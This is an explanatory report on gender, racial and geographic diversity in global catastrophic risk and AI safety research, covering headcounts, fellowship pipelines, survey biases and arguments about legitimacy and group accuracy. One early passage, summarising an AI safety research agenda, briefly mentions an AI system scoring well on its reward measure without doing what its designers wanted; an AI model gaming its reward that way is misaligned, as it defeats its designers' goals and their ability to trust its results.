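# Diversity and inclusion in global catastrophic risk and AI safety research: barriers and evidence on interventions

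## What the field is and how people come to work in it

Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the risk of an event that kills a significant fraction of humanity or does comparable harm worldwide. Examples include nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable size. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a permanent global collapse and a long-lasting worldwide dictatorship as examples of such losses. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes the academic side of the work as identifying these risks, mapping their causes, studying their ethics and devising ways to prevent them.

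AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical agenda to an earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems. A system may cause damage as a side effect of its task, score well on its reward measure without doing what its designers wanted, try dangerous actions while it learns, or fail when conditions differ from those of its training. It may also do more work than people can check. Current research on alignment (giving systems the right objectives), control (constraining harmful behaviour) and interpretability (inspecting a model's internal workings) grew out of that agenda.

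The reference lists of published papers give some idea of how far these subjects overlap. Jehn and colleagues collected all 3,437 documents in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, that mention either GCR or existential risk, and grouped those that cite the same works. This produced ten relevant groups, including AI, climate change, pandemics, governance and food security. The field's founding texts shared more references with the AI and climate groups than with the others, in AI's case probably because many early scholars were especially interested in it. But the search found only documents that use one of the two phrases. An engineer can work on AI safety for a whole career without using either, and a specialist in food supplies after a catastrophe may never work on AI. Headcounts of GCR authors and AI safety staff therefore cover different people, even though "the field" is used for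 convenience to mean all of them.

### Origins and money

People have feared a man-made end to humanity since at least the first nuclear weapons, but the research field is much younger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a book he co-edited in 2008 popularized the term "global catastrophic risk". Several early researchers, including Bostrom, had ties to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about AI as a threat to human survival, were the main early influences on AI safety.

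The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 with Bostrom as director and closed in 2024. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, according to the timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, dates from the same period.

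Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, then became the field's main source of staff and money. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, connects this period with longtermism, the ethical view that protecting humanity's long-run future deserves great weight. More recently, researchers have built links with older disciplines such as disaster studies (Beard and Torres, 2024).

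Funding is still concentrated. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, guesses that well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. The review also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

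### How many people work in AI safety

The usual estimate of the AI safety field's size in 2025 is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. It comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). McAleese, who had put the total at about 400 three years earlier, used an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each.

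Part of the increase is probably due to a more complete list. In McAleese's newer data, technical staff grew by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. Working backwards at those rates gives about 570 people in 2022, rather than 400. The older figure was also uncertain. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) also estimated 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000.

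Readers commenting on McAleese's post pointed out problems with the 2025 total. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, objected that the method counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics. He put his own centre's technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10, and added that many Chinese groups were missing. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought the count for that centre was too high, since only perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed did relevant work. McAleese largely accepted both points. The omission of Chinese groups matters most here, because it makes the field look more American and British than it is.

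Safety headcounts at AI companies are also uncertain. McAleese's lists include about 105 people across Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, including around 200 at OpenAI, where McAleese counted 25. Hiring in the six months between the two counts is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference, so the two writers presumably counted different jobs.

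No reliable count of the people working in the field exists for 2026, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists one among the things someone should publish. The field has certainly grown a great deal since 2017. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that it had a few dozen full-time workers that year and over a thousand in 2025.

### The usual way in

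Newcomers to AI safety research mostly take the same steps in the same order. They hear about the subject, take an introductory course, win a place on a fellowship, get a reference from an established researcher there, and find a first job, after which some stay in the field and others leave.

People often first encounter the field through a podcast, a video, a widely read forecast such as *AI 2027*, or a student group. 80,000 Hours reports that in a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific recruitment or training project among the most important influences on their choice of career path. News also draws people in, and its influence has grown recently. Kairos (2026), a non-profit that supports university groups, received 6,000 applications for one round of SPAR, its large research training programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many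 applicants mentioned recent events such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

BlueDot Impact runs the best-known introductory courses, which have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs. McAleese's total for the whole workforce is only 1,100, and it is unlikely that almost all of those people took BlueDot's courses. BlueDot probably defines an AI safety job much more broadly than McAleese does.

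The next step is a fellowship, a paid training programme of weeks or months in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. The most prominent is MATS, which began as a part-time project of Stanford students and had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in the summer of 2026. Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, most of them in Berkeley and the rest in London. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when their work gets stuck.

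Some mentors assign projects. In the largest group, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch ideas at the start of the summer, and the fellows spend about a week trying some before they state their preferences. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium. They can then apply for 6 to 12 more months of funding, which about 80% of applicants received in recent rounds.

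For its winter 2027 round, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing, and covers housing, food and travel. Its seven tracks now include policy, biosecurity and founding new organisations as well as technical research. AI companies run similar schemes. OpenAI, for instance, gives its safety fellows a monthly stipend, computing and mentors, and expects them to finish with a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or dataset.

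These programmes have multiplied. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows will finish in 2026, about twice the number of people McAleese counted as employed in AI safety in 2025. One person can complete several programmes, so the number of individuals is smaller, but existing organisations still could not employ them all. Fellowships are also hard to get, since many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

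In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the strongest signal in hiring was a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate. It counted for more than credentials, interviews or publications. He attributes this to a shortage of senior people. An organisation with nobody free to train a beginner wants proof that a new hire can work alone. A fellowship can provide that proof because a known researcher has watched the fellow work for three months. Professors' letters are less useful because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Equally able candidates who haven't done a fellowship have no easy substitute. Teichman's report synthesises the impressions of people whom MATS chose to interview, and MATS trains the candidates in question, but his account agrees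 with how the programmes describe themselves.

People take their first jobs in the field at non-profit research groups, universities, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and AI companies. The companies fill many of their safety engineering jobs with existing staff, so fellows compete mainly for the research roles.

People who do not want to be researchers have a less structured route into the field. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of only about 300 fellowship places in 2026 for non-research work, which includes running programmes and managing organisations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that personal connections are the most promising way for a generalist to find a job. This is a considerable obstacle for anyone who lives far from the people already in the field or does not know them.

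Very little is known about the last stage, staying in the field. MATS states that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This figure comes from MATS itself, has no comparison group (similar people who did not take part), and combines people who finished years ago with people who finished the previous autumn. It is better evidence about entering the field than about staying in it.

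### Underrepresented compared with whom

A group is underrepresented when its share of the field is well below its share of some comparison population. The choice of population can reverse the result. For example, a hypothetical organisation has 100 researchers, 25 of them women. Women are about half of the world's population, so by that comparison about 50 of the researchers would be women. But if women earn 20% of the computer science degrees in the country where the organisation recruits, the expected number is 20, and the organisation has more women than expected.

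Each comparison addresses a different complaint. World population is the natural standard for someone who thinks the people a catastrophe would harm should help decide how to prevent it, since a global catastrophe could harm anyone. Computer science graduates are a better standard for judging recruitment, because they could plausibly have applied. Comparing the field with working AI researchers shows whether it is less diverse than the neighbouring profession. This last standard is the easiest to meet, because the profession has already lost people who gave up computing at school or left after a first job, and a field with the same makeup would reproduce that loss.

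Neither technical standard of comparison suits a large part of the field. Nearly half of the people McAleese counted do non-technical work, and graduates in law, politics or economics would be a fairer comparison for them. GCR research also draws on agriculture, climate modelling, psychology and philosophy, and no single profession matches that mix.

The regions that seem underrepresented also depend on the comparison group. The field is centred on the United States and Britain, and it lacks people from most of Asia, Africa and Latin America when compared with the world population. If the comparison is with AI researchers, the most conspicuous absence is probably China. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang found in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) that the United States and China were extending their lead in producing and attracting top AI talent while Europe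 faltered.

Even the term "AI researchers" has no fixed definition. In June 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a stricter definition of the AI development workforce, limited to people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems. It still found about 1.6 million American job postings since 2010, and most of those jobs are not research. Comparing a percentage from such workforce statistics with the staff of a small AI safety institute therefore means comparing a group made up largely of engineers with a group of researchers.

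## Who works in the field: the counts and how far to trust them

The evidence on who works in the field comes mainly from a count of published authors, a recurring survey of effective altruists and a small survey of alignment researchers. The three sources cover different groups, and none covers the staff of AI safety organisations as a whole.

### Authors of published research

Jehn and colleagues looked at who wrote the GCR literature and what it was about. Their count has a big advantage over a survey because nobody had to agree to take part. They ran their search on 3 July 2024 and kept 1,105 of the 3,437 documents for the review. They dropped documents that shared almost no references with the others, and groups of documents that used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, such as in discussing a patient's illness.

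About 75% of the authors were men, as were all ten of the most prolific. In research on global resilience and food security, which includes work on feeding people after a catastrophe, the share was about 85%. The founding texts and the work on AI and risk management were also written largely by men. Only pandemics and biotechnology had close to equal numbers of men and women. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of subjects. If pandemic research grew faster than the rest, women's share of the field would rise even if no subject had become more open to them.

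The all-male top ten is weaker evidence than it looks. If a quarter of authors are women, and women are as likely as men to be prolific, ten authors picked at random would all be men about one time in 18. The ten are also not independent of one another, since many of them work at the same few institutions. The 85% for food security has a similar problem. A small group writes most of that literature, and several of the field's most prolific authors work at one organisation, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, where Jehn also works. The figure may reflect one network's hiring and co-authorship more than anything about the subject.

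Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed about 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada followed, and very few authors came from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The search phrases were in English, so a researcher who writes about nuclear winter in Chinese or Portuguese would probably not appear. The 60% figure is therefore likely too high as an estimate of the American and British share of everyone who studies these risks, though it is a better estimate of their share of those who publish under the field's own name.

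Jehn and colleagues inferred people's gender from their first names instead of asking them, using gender-guesser, a program that returns the gender a name usually indicates. They acknowledge that this can misrepresent individuals and that the program has no category for people who are neither men nor women, but they argue that individual mistakes don't matter because they report only totals.

If a program that classifies authors by gender gets the same percentage of men and women wrong, it makes an unequal field look more balanced than it is. Suppose a literature has 75 male and 25 female authors, and the program misclassifies 5% of each group. It counts about four men as women and about one woman as a man, so the reported share of women rises from 25% to 27.5%.

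Names that the program cannot classify are a bigger worry. Many Chinese given names lose the characters that hint at gender when written in Latin letters, and "Andrea" is usually a man in Italy and a woman in Germany. If the unclassified names are dropped, the result describes authors with familiar Western names. In describing their method, Jehn and colleagues give neither an error rate nor the number of names the program could not classify.

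Looking up each author's pronouns is slower but avoids most of these problems. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026), a study of researchers in natural language processing, determined gender from the pronouns in university profiles, news articles, personal websites and CVs rather than from names. It covered 150 authors who work on fairness and 600 who work on other topics, and recorded only one gender as unknown. Those were prominent authors, who are easy to look up, and the method would work less well for someone with a single paper. Still, a few hundred names would cover the most active GCR authors, so checking the 75% this way is feasible.

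The 75% figure also combines all years up to 2024, so it cannot show whether the balance is changing. Recent authors account for most of the total, because the literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

### The EA Survey

The EA Survey, which has run since 2014, does show change over time. The research organisation Rethink Priorities now conducts it. The latest results are from 2024, when 2,078 people took part, and the trend lines in Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* still end in that year.

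The survey is open to anyone who identifies with effective altruism, however loosely. Many respondents are students, donors with unrelated jobs, or people who care mainly about global poverty or animals. The survey therefore gives a better picture of a group the field recruits from than of the people who work in the field.

In 2024, 68.8% of respondents were men, 26.3% were women, 4% were non-binary and 0.9% described themselves in another way. Three quarters were white, 10.3% were Asian and 4.9% gave two or more racial identities. 34.4% lived in the United States and 13.5% in the United Kingdom. About 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live.

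| Year | Respondents who stated a gender | Men | Women | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 863 | 75.9% | 22.5% | no figure |
| 2015 | 1,911 | 73.8% | 24.2% | no figure |
| 2017 | 1,160 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 88.5% |
| 2018 | 2,651 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 83.4% |
| 2019 | 2,111 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 80.5% |
| 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% |
| 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% |

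Women's share rose by about seven percentage points between 2014 and 2018 and has not risen since. The share of white people has fallen by more than 13 percentage points since 2017, mostly after women's share had stopped growing.

The drop in women's share between 2022 and 2024 is hard to interpret because far fewer people answered the survey in 2024. The number of men who answered fell by 39%, and the number of women by 47%. Women may have left the movement faster than men, or they may have been less willing to fill in another long questionnaire.

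People who joined the movement recently include more women and fewer white people than people who joined early. Recruitment may have improved, but the same pattern would appear if it had never changed and women left sooner than men, because the early cohorts would by now have lost more of their women. The total has been flat since 2018, which is a reason not to credit recruitment alone.

The survey also asked how people mainly hope to do good through their careers, and men and women answered differently.

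| Main career strategy | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 20.2% | 14.0% |
| Earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) | 17.2% | 9.9% |
| Building organisations | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| Building the community | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| Communication | 4.1% | 7.5% |

The sample had 1,318 men and 504 women, so these percentages mean that about 266 men and 71 women chose research. Women therefore make up roughly 21% of those who want to do research, compared with 39% of those who want to build organisations. If the field's employers recruit from this population without favouring either sex, their research teams will be more male than their operations teams, and a headcount of all staff won't show the difference.

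Of the 1,652 respondents who named at least one university, about 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one in the top 200. Oxford was the most common, followed by Cambridge and Harvard. EA groups have recruited heavily at these universities, which probably explains part of the concentration.

### What self-selection does to a survey

Rethink Priorities publishes a margin of error with the gender figures. For women in 2024, it runs from 24.2% to 28.4%. This covers only the variation to expect if the respondents were a random sample of effective altruists, which they are not because they chose to respond.

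Suppose a community has 1,000 members, 300 of them women, and 40% of the men but only 25% of the women answer a survey. That gives 280 men and 75 women, so the survey reports that 21% of the community is female when the true figure is 30%. The usual margin of error would run from about 17% to 25% and exclude the true figure. A bigger survey would not correct this. With ten times as many members and the same response rates, the estimate would still be 21%, with a much narrower margin of error.

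Election pollsters face the same difficulty and partly correct for it. They know from a census how many women there are, so if too few respond, they can give each woman's answer more weight. There is no census of effective altruists, and Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, an analysis of an earlier wave, says this makes it difficult to be confident in the demographic figures or even in the changes from year to year.

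Survey organisers can check whether the results depend on how people reached the survey. If one route, such as a newsletter, a forum or a friend's link, brought in very different people, the overall figure would depend heavily on how many came that way. In one earlier wave, the share of respondents who were not solely white ranged from 17% to 28% across nearly all the routes. The exception was an email to organisers of local groups, at 36%, and many of those groups are in countries where most people are not white. This is mildly reassuring, but the check cannot detect a group that avoids the survey whatever the route.

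Conference registrations provide a check on the survey figures, and they show a more diverse group. At the Centre for Effective Altruism's events around 2020 and 2021, women and non-binary people made up 32% to 40% of attendees, and 27% to 49% of attendees were not white. The corresponding figures in the 2020 survey were 29.5% and 18.5%. Applicants and attendees had broadly similar demographics, so the organisers' choice of whom to admit does not explain the gap. But attendees are younger and more often students, and students in the survey were also slightly more female and less white than other respondents. Neither source is a fair sample of the movement. A cautious estimate is that women make up between a quarter and a third of it.

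### Alignment researchers in 2024

The best-known figure for the gender ratio in technical AI safety is more than two years old. In the spring of 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers and, separately, effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the roughly 125 alignment researchers who responded, and by about two to one among the roughly 250 effective altruists.

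AE Studio found nearly all of these people by posting on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. The alignment sample included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research as well as people from training programmes. Most were under 30, and about 60% had been involved for less than two years.

A nine-to-one ratio of men to women among 125 people means 12 or 13 women. Even if the sample had been random, the true share of women could plausibly have been anywhere from 6% to 16%. Any claim based on this sample about what women in alignment think rests on the answers of about a dozen people.

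The sample was not random, but it was large enough relative to the field to limit how far off its share of women could be. The headcount and growth rate in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* imply roughly 510 technical staff in 2024. If all 125 respondents were among them, about 385 people did not answer. For women to have made up 20% of the field, they would have had to be about 23% of those 385. That is possible, especially if women in AI safety spent less time on LessWrong than men did. For women to have made up half the field, that figure would have had to be 63%, which is very hard to believe.

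Technical alignment in 2024 was overwhelmingly male, though "nine to one" is more precise than the data support. The figure should now be treated as historical, because the workforce has grown since and no comparable survey has replaced AE Studio's.

### Women in AI research and computer science

Whether these shares are low for people with the relevant training depends on which AI workforce is used for comparison. For researchers, the best match is probably the data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which come from Zeki, a company that identifies people by what they have produced, such as papers, data repositories and new models. By this measure, women were 27.65% of AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025 and 27.43% in the United Kingdom. Among the 21 countries covered, the share was highest in Saudi Arabia, at 32.3%, and below 20% in Brazil, South Korea and Japan.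 The gender balance has stayed flat in almost every country since 2010. The data leave out China, which publishes more AI research than any other country.

Other baselines differ widely, even for one country and year. According to Stanford HAI, women earned 31% of American doctorates in AI software subjects in 2024. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026) cites a US National Science Foundation figure of 17.3% (51 of 295) for AI doctorates that year. Both can be right, because the National Science Foundation counts only doctorates it classes as AI, while Stanford HAI follows a broader White House list of relevant majors. That list includes computer programming and applied mathematics, which brings Stanford HAI's total to about 6,000 doctorates.

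The share of women also depends on which job titles are counted. LinkedIn data, also from WomenTech Network's compilation, put women at 34.3% of American AI professionals in 2025. But they held only 19% of posts called "Member of Technical Staff" in May 2026, down from 23% in 2021. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give that title to many of their researchers and engineers, so it is the closer match for technical AI safety. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot study of working conditions in AI, cites an older figure of 22% for AI and machine learning, and an early UNESCO estimate of 12% for AI researchers is still in use.

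| Population | Women | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors of GCR research | about 25% | all years to 2024 | Jehn and colleagues |
| Effective altruists | 26.3% | 2024 | EA Survey |
| Alignment researchers | about 10% | 2024 | AE Studio |
| AI authors and inventors, US | 27.65% | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, US | 34.3% | 2025 | WomenTech Network |
| Members of Technical Staff | 19% | May 2026 | WomenTech Network |
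| New AI software doctorates, US | 31% | 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| New doctorates classed as AI, US | 17.3% | 2024 | WomenTech Network |
| New computing bachelor's degrees, average of mostly rich countries | 22% | 2023 | Stanford HAI |

The share of men is about the same among GCR authors, effective altruists and American AI researchers. Each count has enough error that a difference of one or two points isn't meaningful. But AI researchers are a lenient comparison for GCR research, because many GCR authors never needed a computing degree, and women earn nearly 60% of American degrees across all subjects.

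The alignment researchers of 2024 are the exception, with a smaller share of women than every current baseline in the table, including the narrowest. AE Studio remarked that such a ratio is "not unfamiliar in engineering spaces", which is fair, but women made up a larger share of AI engineering as a whole. Either technical AI safety lost or failed to attract women who were already in AI, or the survey missed many of them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

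The EA movement seems to differ from the AI profession more in race than in gender. Stanford HAI compares each group's share of American AI degrees with its share of all degrees. By this measure, Black, Hispanic and Native American graduates are underrepresented in AI software at every level, and Asian graduates are heavily overrepresented. More than half of AI software doctorates go to people who are not American residents. The EA Survey's respondents, by contrast, are 75% white and 10.3% Asian. Geography explains some of the difference, because about a third of respondents live in European countries outside the United Kingdom, and nearly all of those respondents are white. The survey also uses American racial categories, which don't fit every country well.

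### What hardly anyone has measured

All the figures on race above come from the EA movement or from AI education. There appears to be no published count of staff at AI safety organisations by race. *Whose Safety?* (2026) comes nearest. It examined 2,182 AI safety papers from six years of publications and found that none of them named Black or African-diaspora communities, but this doesn't show how many of the papers had Black authors. The look-up method that works for gender would be little use here, because people state their pronouns online far more often than their race, so a count would require asking staff directly.

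Almost as little is known about class. University rank is a poor proxy, since a scholarship student and a banker's child can both attend Oxford. The 2020 EA Survey included one question about financial or employment instability in childhood, and relatively few respondents reported any. This fits the survey researchers' impression that effective altruists come from strikingly well-off backgrounds, but the question was narrow and the researchers would not choose it again. Disability has received even less attention, and no published survey of AI safety staff seems to cover it.

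Women are scarcer in the AI industry's senior posts, which matters because the people in those posts hire, fund and write references. According to LinkedIn's 2026 figures, reported by CIO Dive, the gender gap in AI is about 15 percentage points wider among top executives than below them. In an analysis of 140 of the best-funded AI companies based in California, women held 15% of board seats, and more than 40% of the boards had no women (reported in Fortune, 2025).

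It is unknown whether AI safety follows the same pattern. In AE Studio's sample, 18% of alignment researchers, or about 22 people, said they led or helped to lead an organisation. If women were as common among these leaders as in the whole sample, two of the 22 would be women. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check the actual number, but a difference between one woman and four would be too small to interpret.

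No count of mentors by pronoun seems to exist, though this would be the easiest gap in the data to fill. Programmes usually publish their mentors' names, and even MATS has only about 100 mentors, so one person could look up every mentor's pronouns in a few days.

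## Whether a narrow membership changes the research

People who want the field to be more diverse usually give one of three reasons. Some think it is illegitimate for a small and unusual group to decide which futures count as catastrophic. Others expect a mixed group to judge more accurately, and a third group thinks that researchers with similar lives overlook the same subjects.

Each of these reasons supports a different kind of diversity. Legitimacy depends on whose values the field reflects, and accuracy depends on how much its members' predictions differ. Which subjects the field overlooks depends on what its members have lived through or studied. Counting women or nationalities doesn't measure any of these directly, so the field could include many more of both and still do the same research.

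### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp made the legitimacy argument as insiders, since in 2021 they worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarians hold that people should bring about as much well-being as possible, including by creating more happy people.

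The argument starts from Bostrom's definition of existential risk, under which any permanent failure to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe. Maturity means roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. The definition covers both nuclear extinction and a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find it odd to class these together, and they are probably right. Anyone who applies the definition has therefore answered a moral question before assessing any risk.

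The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. He proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then work out what that potential is in a "long reflection". Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot identify threats to this potential before defining it. People also disagree about which risks are worth taking. Transhumanists see slower technological progress as a danger, while others see it as a precaution.

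This objection is much weaker against research on extinction or mass death, which nearly everyone wants to avoid. Someone who models harvests after a nuclear war doesn't need a view on technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp therefore propose separating the study of such risks from ethical questions about which futures are desirable, which the field could do without changing its membership.

Their evidence that techno-utopian values are rare is indirect, because it comes from two surveys that didn't sample the general public. In one, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The other, a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, found that 90% were men.

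AE Studio's 2024 survey is more informative, because it shows that strong longtermism is a minority view even among effective altruists. Only about 25% of the effective altruists surveyed agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, although respondents predicted that more than 40% would. They also rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but expected other effective altruists to put AI risk first. Funding matched these expectations better than it matched their own views. If funders set the agenda, recruiting members with different values may not change it much.

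Cremer and Kemp argue that the field seeks political influence and has some, in response to the objection that researchers only write papers. A report by the UN Secretary-General took up the idea of existential risk, and Boris Johnson referred to Ord's work while British prime minister.

A better reply is that small fields naturally attract people with unusual values. Vegetarians are presumably overrepresented among people who study animal welfare, and few would call that illegitimate. On this view, an unrepresentative field is just a division of labour, in which people with different moral views may each achieve more by their own standards if they concentrate on the problems they care about most. Longtermists, for example, care far more about extinction than most people do, and they have little say over schools, hospitals or pensions.

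Some of the field's proposals would affect everyone. Bostrom has argued that certain future inventions could devastate civilisation unless governments watched everybody in real time, perhaps through cameras and microphones that all citizens would have to wear. Those citizens would have as much at stake as the researchers. Defenders of the field can answer that no group of researchers could impose such a scheme, since democratic governments consult many others first. The legitimacy argument is therefore stronger when researchers have more influence. Someone who advises an AI company on whether to release a model has much more influence than a philosopher who writes about population ethics.

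Longtermists also object that only living people can vote in a democracy. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to be cautious about catastrophes that could kill them, and they cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and that the public has little desire to use nuclear weapons. Voters' self-interest offers less protection against harms a century away.

Even if the legitimacy argument succeeds, more diverse hiring is a weak remedy. A field with equal numbers of men and women from every continent would still consist of highly educated people who chose to spend their careers studying catastrophic risk. Cremer and Kemp also recommend surveys and citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would deliberate about the field's proposals before governments adopted them. These remedies address the concern about legitimacy better because they give a say to people who will never work in the field.

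After a workshop in May 2023, eighteen researchers made a broader case in the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard and colleagues, 2023). They argue that evidence about these risks is too sparse to show which approach is best, so the field should pursue several. They add that disagreement produces new ideas, that reducing risk requires political coalitions, and that nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right. They also want decisions about which approaches receive support to depend less on a few funders.

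Most of the signatories' case for pluralism concerns methods and values. They add that pluralism entails more diversity of geography, class, culture, gender, race and ability, because global inequality keeps people with different perspectives out of the field. Someone who grew up under a different political system plausibly has a different perspective, but it is less obvious that a man and a woman who took the same degree at Oxford would differ in theirs.

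### When differences make a group more accurate

Cremer and Kemp also claim that diversity makes groups more accurate and matters more than the accuracy of individual members. They rely on theoretical work and simulations by Hong and Page. In the title of their best-known paper, Hong and Page claim only that diverse groups "can" outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers, whereas Cremer and Kemp write that diverse groups "will" be more accurate. According to *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity*, models of this kind suggest that the benefit depends on how complex the task is and how competent the problem solvers are.

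A simpler result, the diversity prediction theorem, makes it possible to see exactly when differences help. Suppose several people predict a quantity whose true value is t. Call one person's prediction x and the average of all the predictions m. That person's error is x − t, which is the same as (x − m) + (m − t). Squaring it gives:

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average this over everyone in the group. The middle term disappears, because the distances above and below an average always cancel. The first term on the right becomes the variance of the predictions, and the last is the same for everyone. Rearranging gives the theorem:

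squared error of the group average = average individual squared error − variance of the predictions

Suppose three forecasters predict what percentage of the world's harvest a volcanic eruption will destroy, and the true figure is 20%.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from the group average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 11 | 81 | 100 |
| B | 17 | 9 | 16 |
| C | 35 | 225 | 196 |
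| Average | 21 | 105 | 104 |

The theorem gives 105 − 104 = 1, and the group average is indeed off by one percentage point. The average is closer than the best individual guess, which is off by three, because A and B guessed too low and C guessed too high.

More variance does not always make the group's prediction more accurate. If someone who predicts 65 replaces B, the variance rises from 104 to 488, but the average squared error rises from 105 to 777, and the group's prediction is now 37, which is 17 points too high. In the formula, a one-unit increase in variance offsets exactly a one-unit increase in average squared error, so for averaged forecasts there is no general rule that diversity matters more than individual accuracy.

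The theorem also has no term for gender, race or nationality. Three men who shared an office could have made the predictions in the table. If a Kenyan woman, a Japanese man and a Brazilian woman all used the same crop model, they might each predict 30. The variance of their predictions would then be zero, so their average would still be 10 points out. Demographic diversity improves accuracy only if people from different backgrounds make different mistakes. They may often do so, but the usual way into AI safety makes this less likely, because newcomers who take the same introductory course and then train under the same mentors may pick up the same assumptions, wherever they come from.

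The theorem also applies only to questions with a true answer, such as forecasts of harvests. When people disagree about whether a low-technology future would be a tragedy, there is no error to measure, so the accuracy argument can't replace the legitimacy argument.

### Experiments on groups

The best-known evidence that women improve a group's performance comes from Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They tested whether groups have something like general intelligence, so that a group good at one task tends to be good at others. They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five and gave the groups tasks involving visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. A single factor accounted for just over 40% of the variation in scores. It also predicted how well groups later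 did at checkers against a computer or at an architectural design task.

Groups with a larger share of women scored higher on this factor, but the correlation was 0.23, so the share of women accounts for only about 5% of the variation between groups. Much of this seems to be due to social sensitivity, which the researchers measured with a test of reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Women did better than men on this test. When the researchers considered social sensitivity, turn-taking and the share of women together, only social sensitivity was statistically significant. A group of men who were good at the eyes test would presumably have done well too.

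The correlation is also with the share of women rather than with diversity. Taken at face value, it implies that an all-female group would do better than a mixed one.

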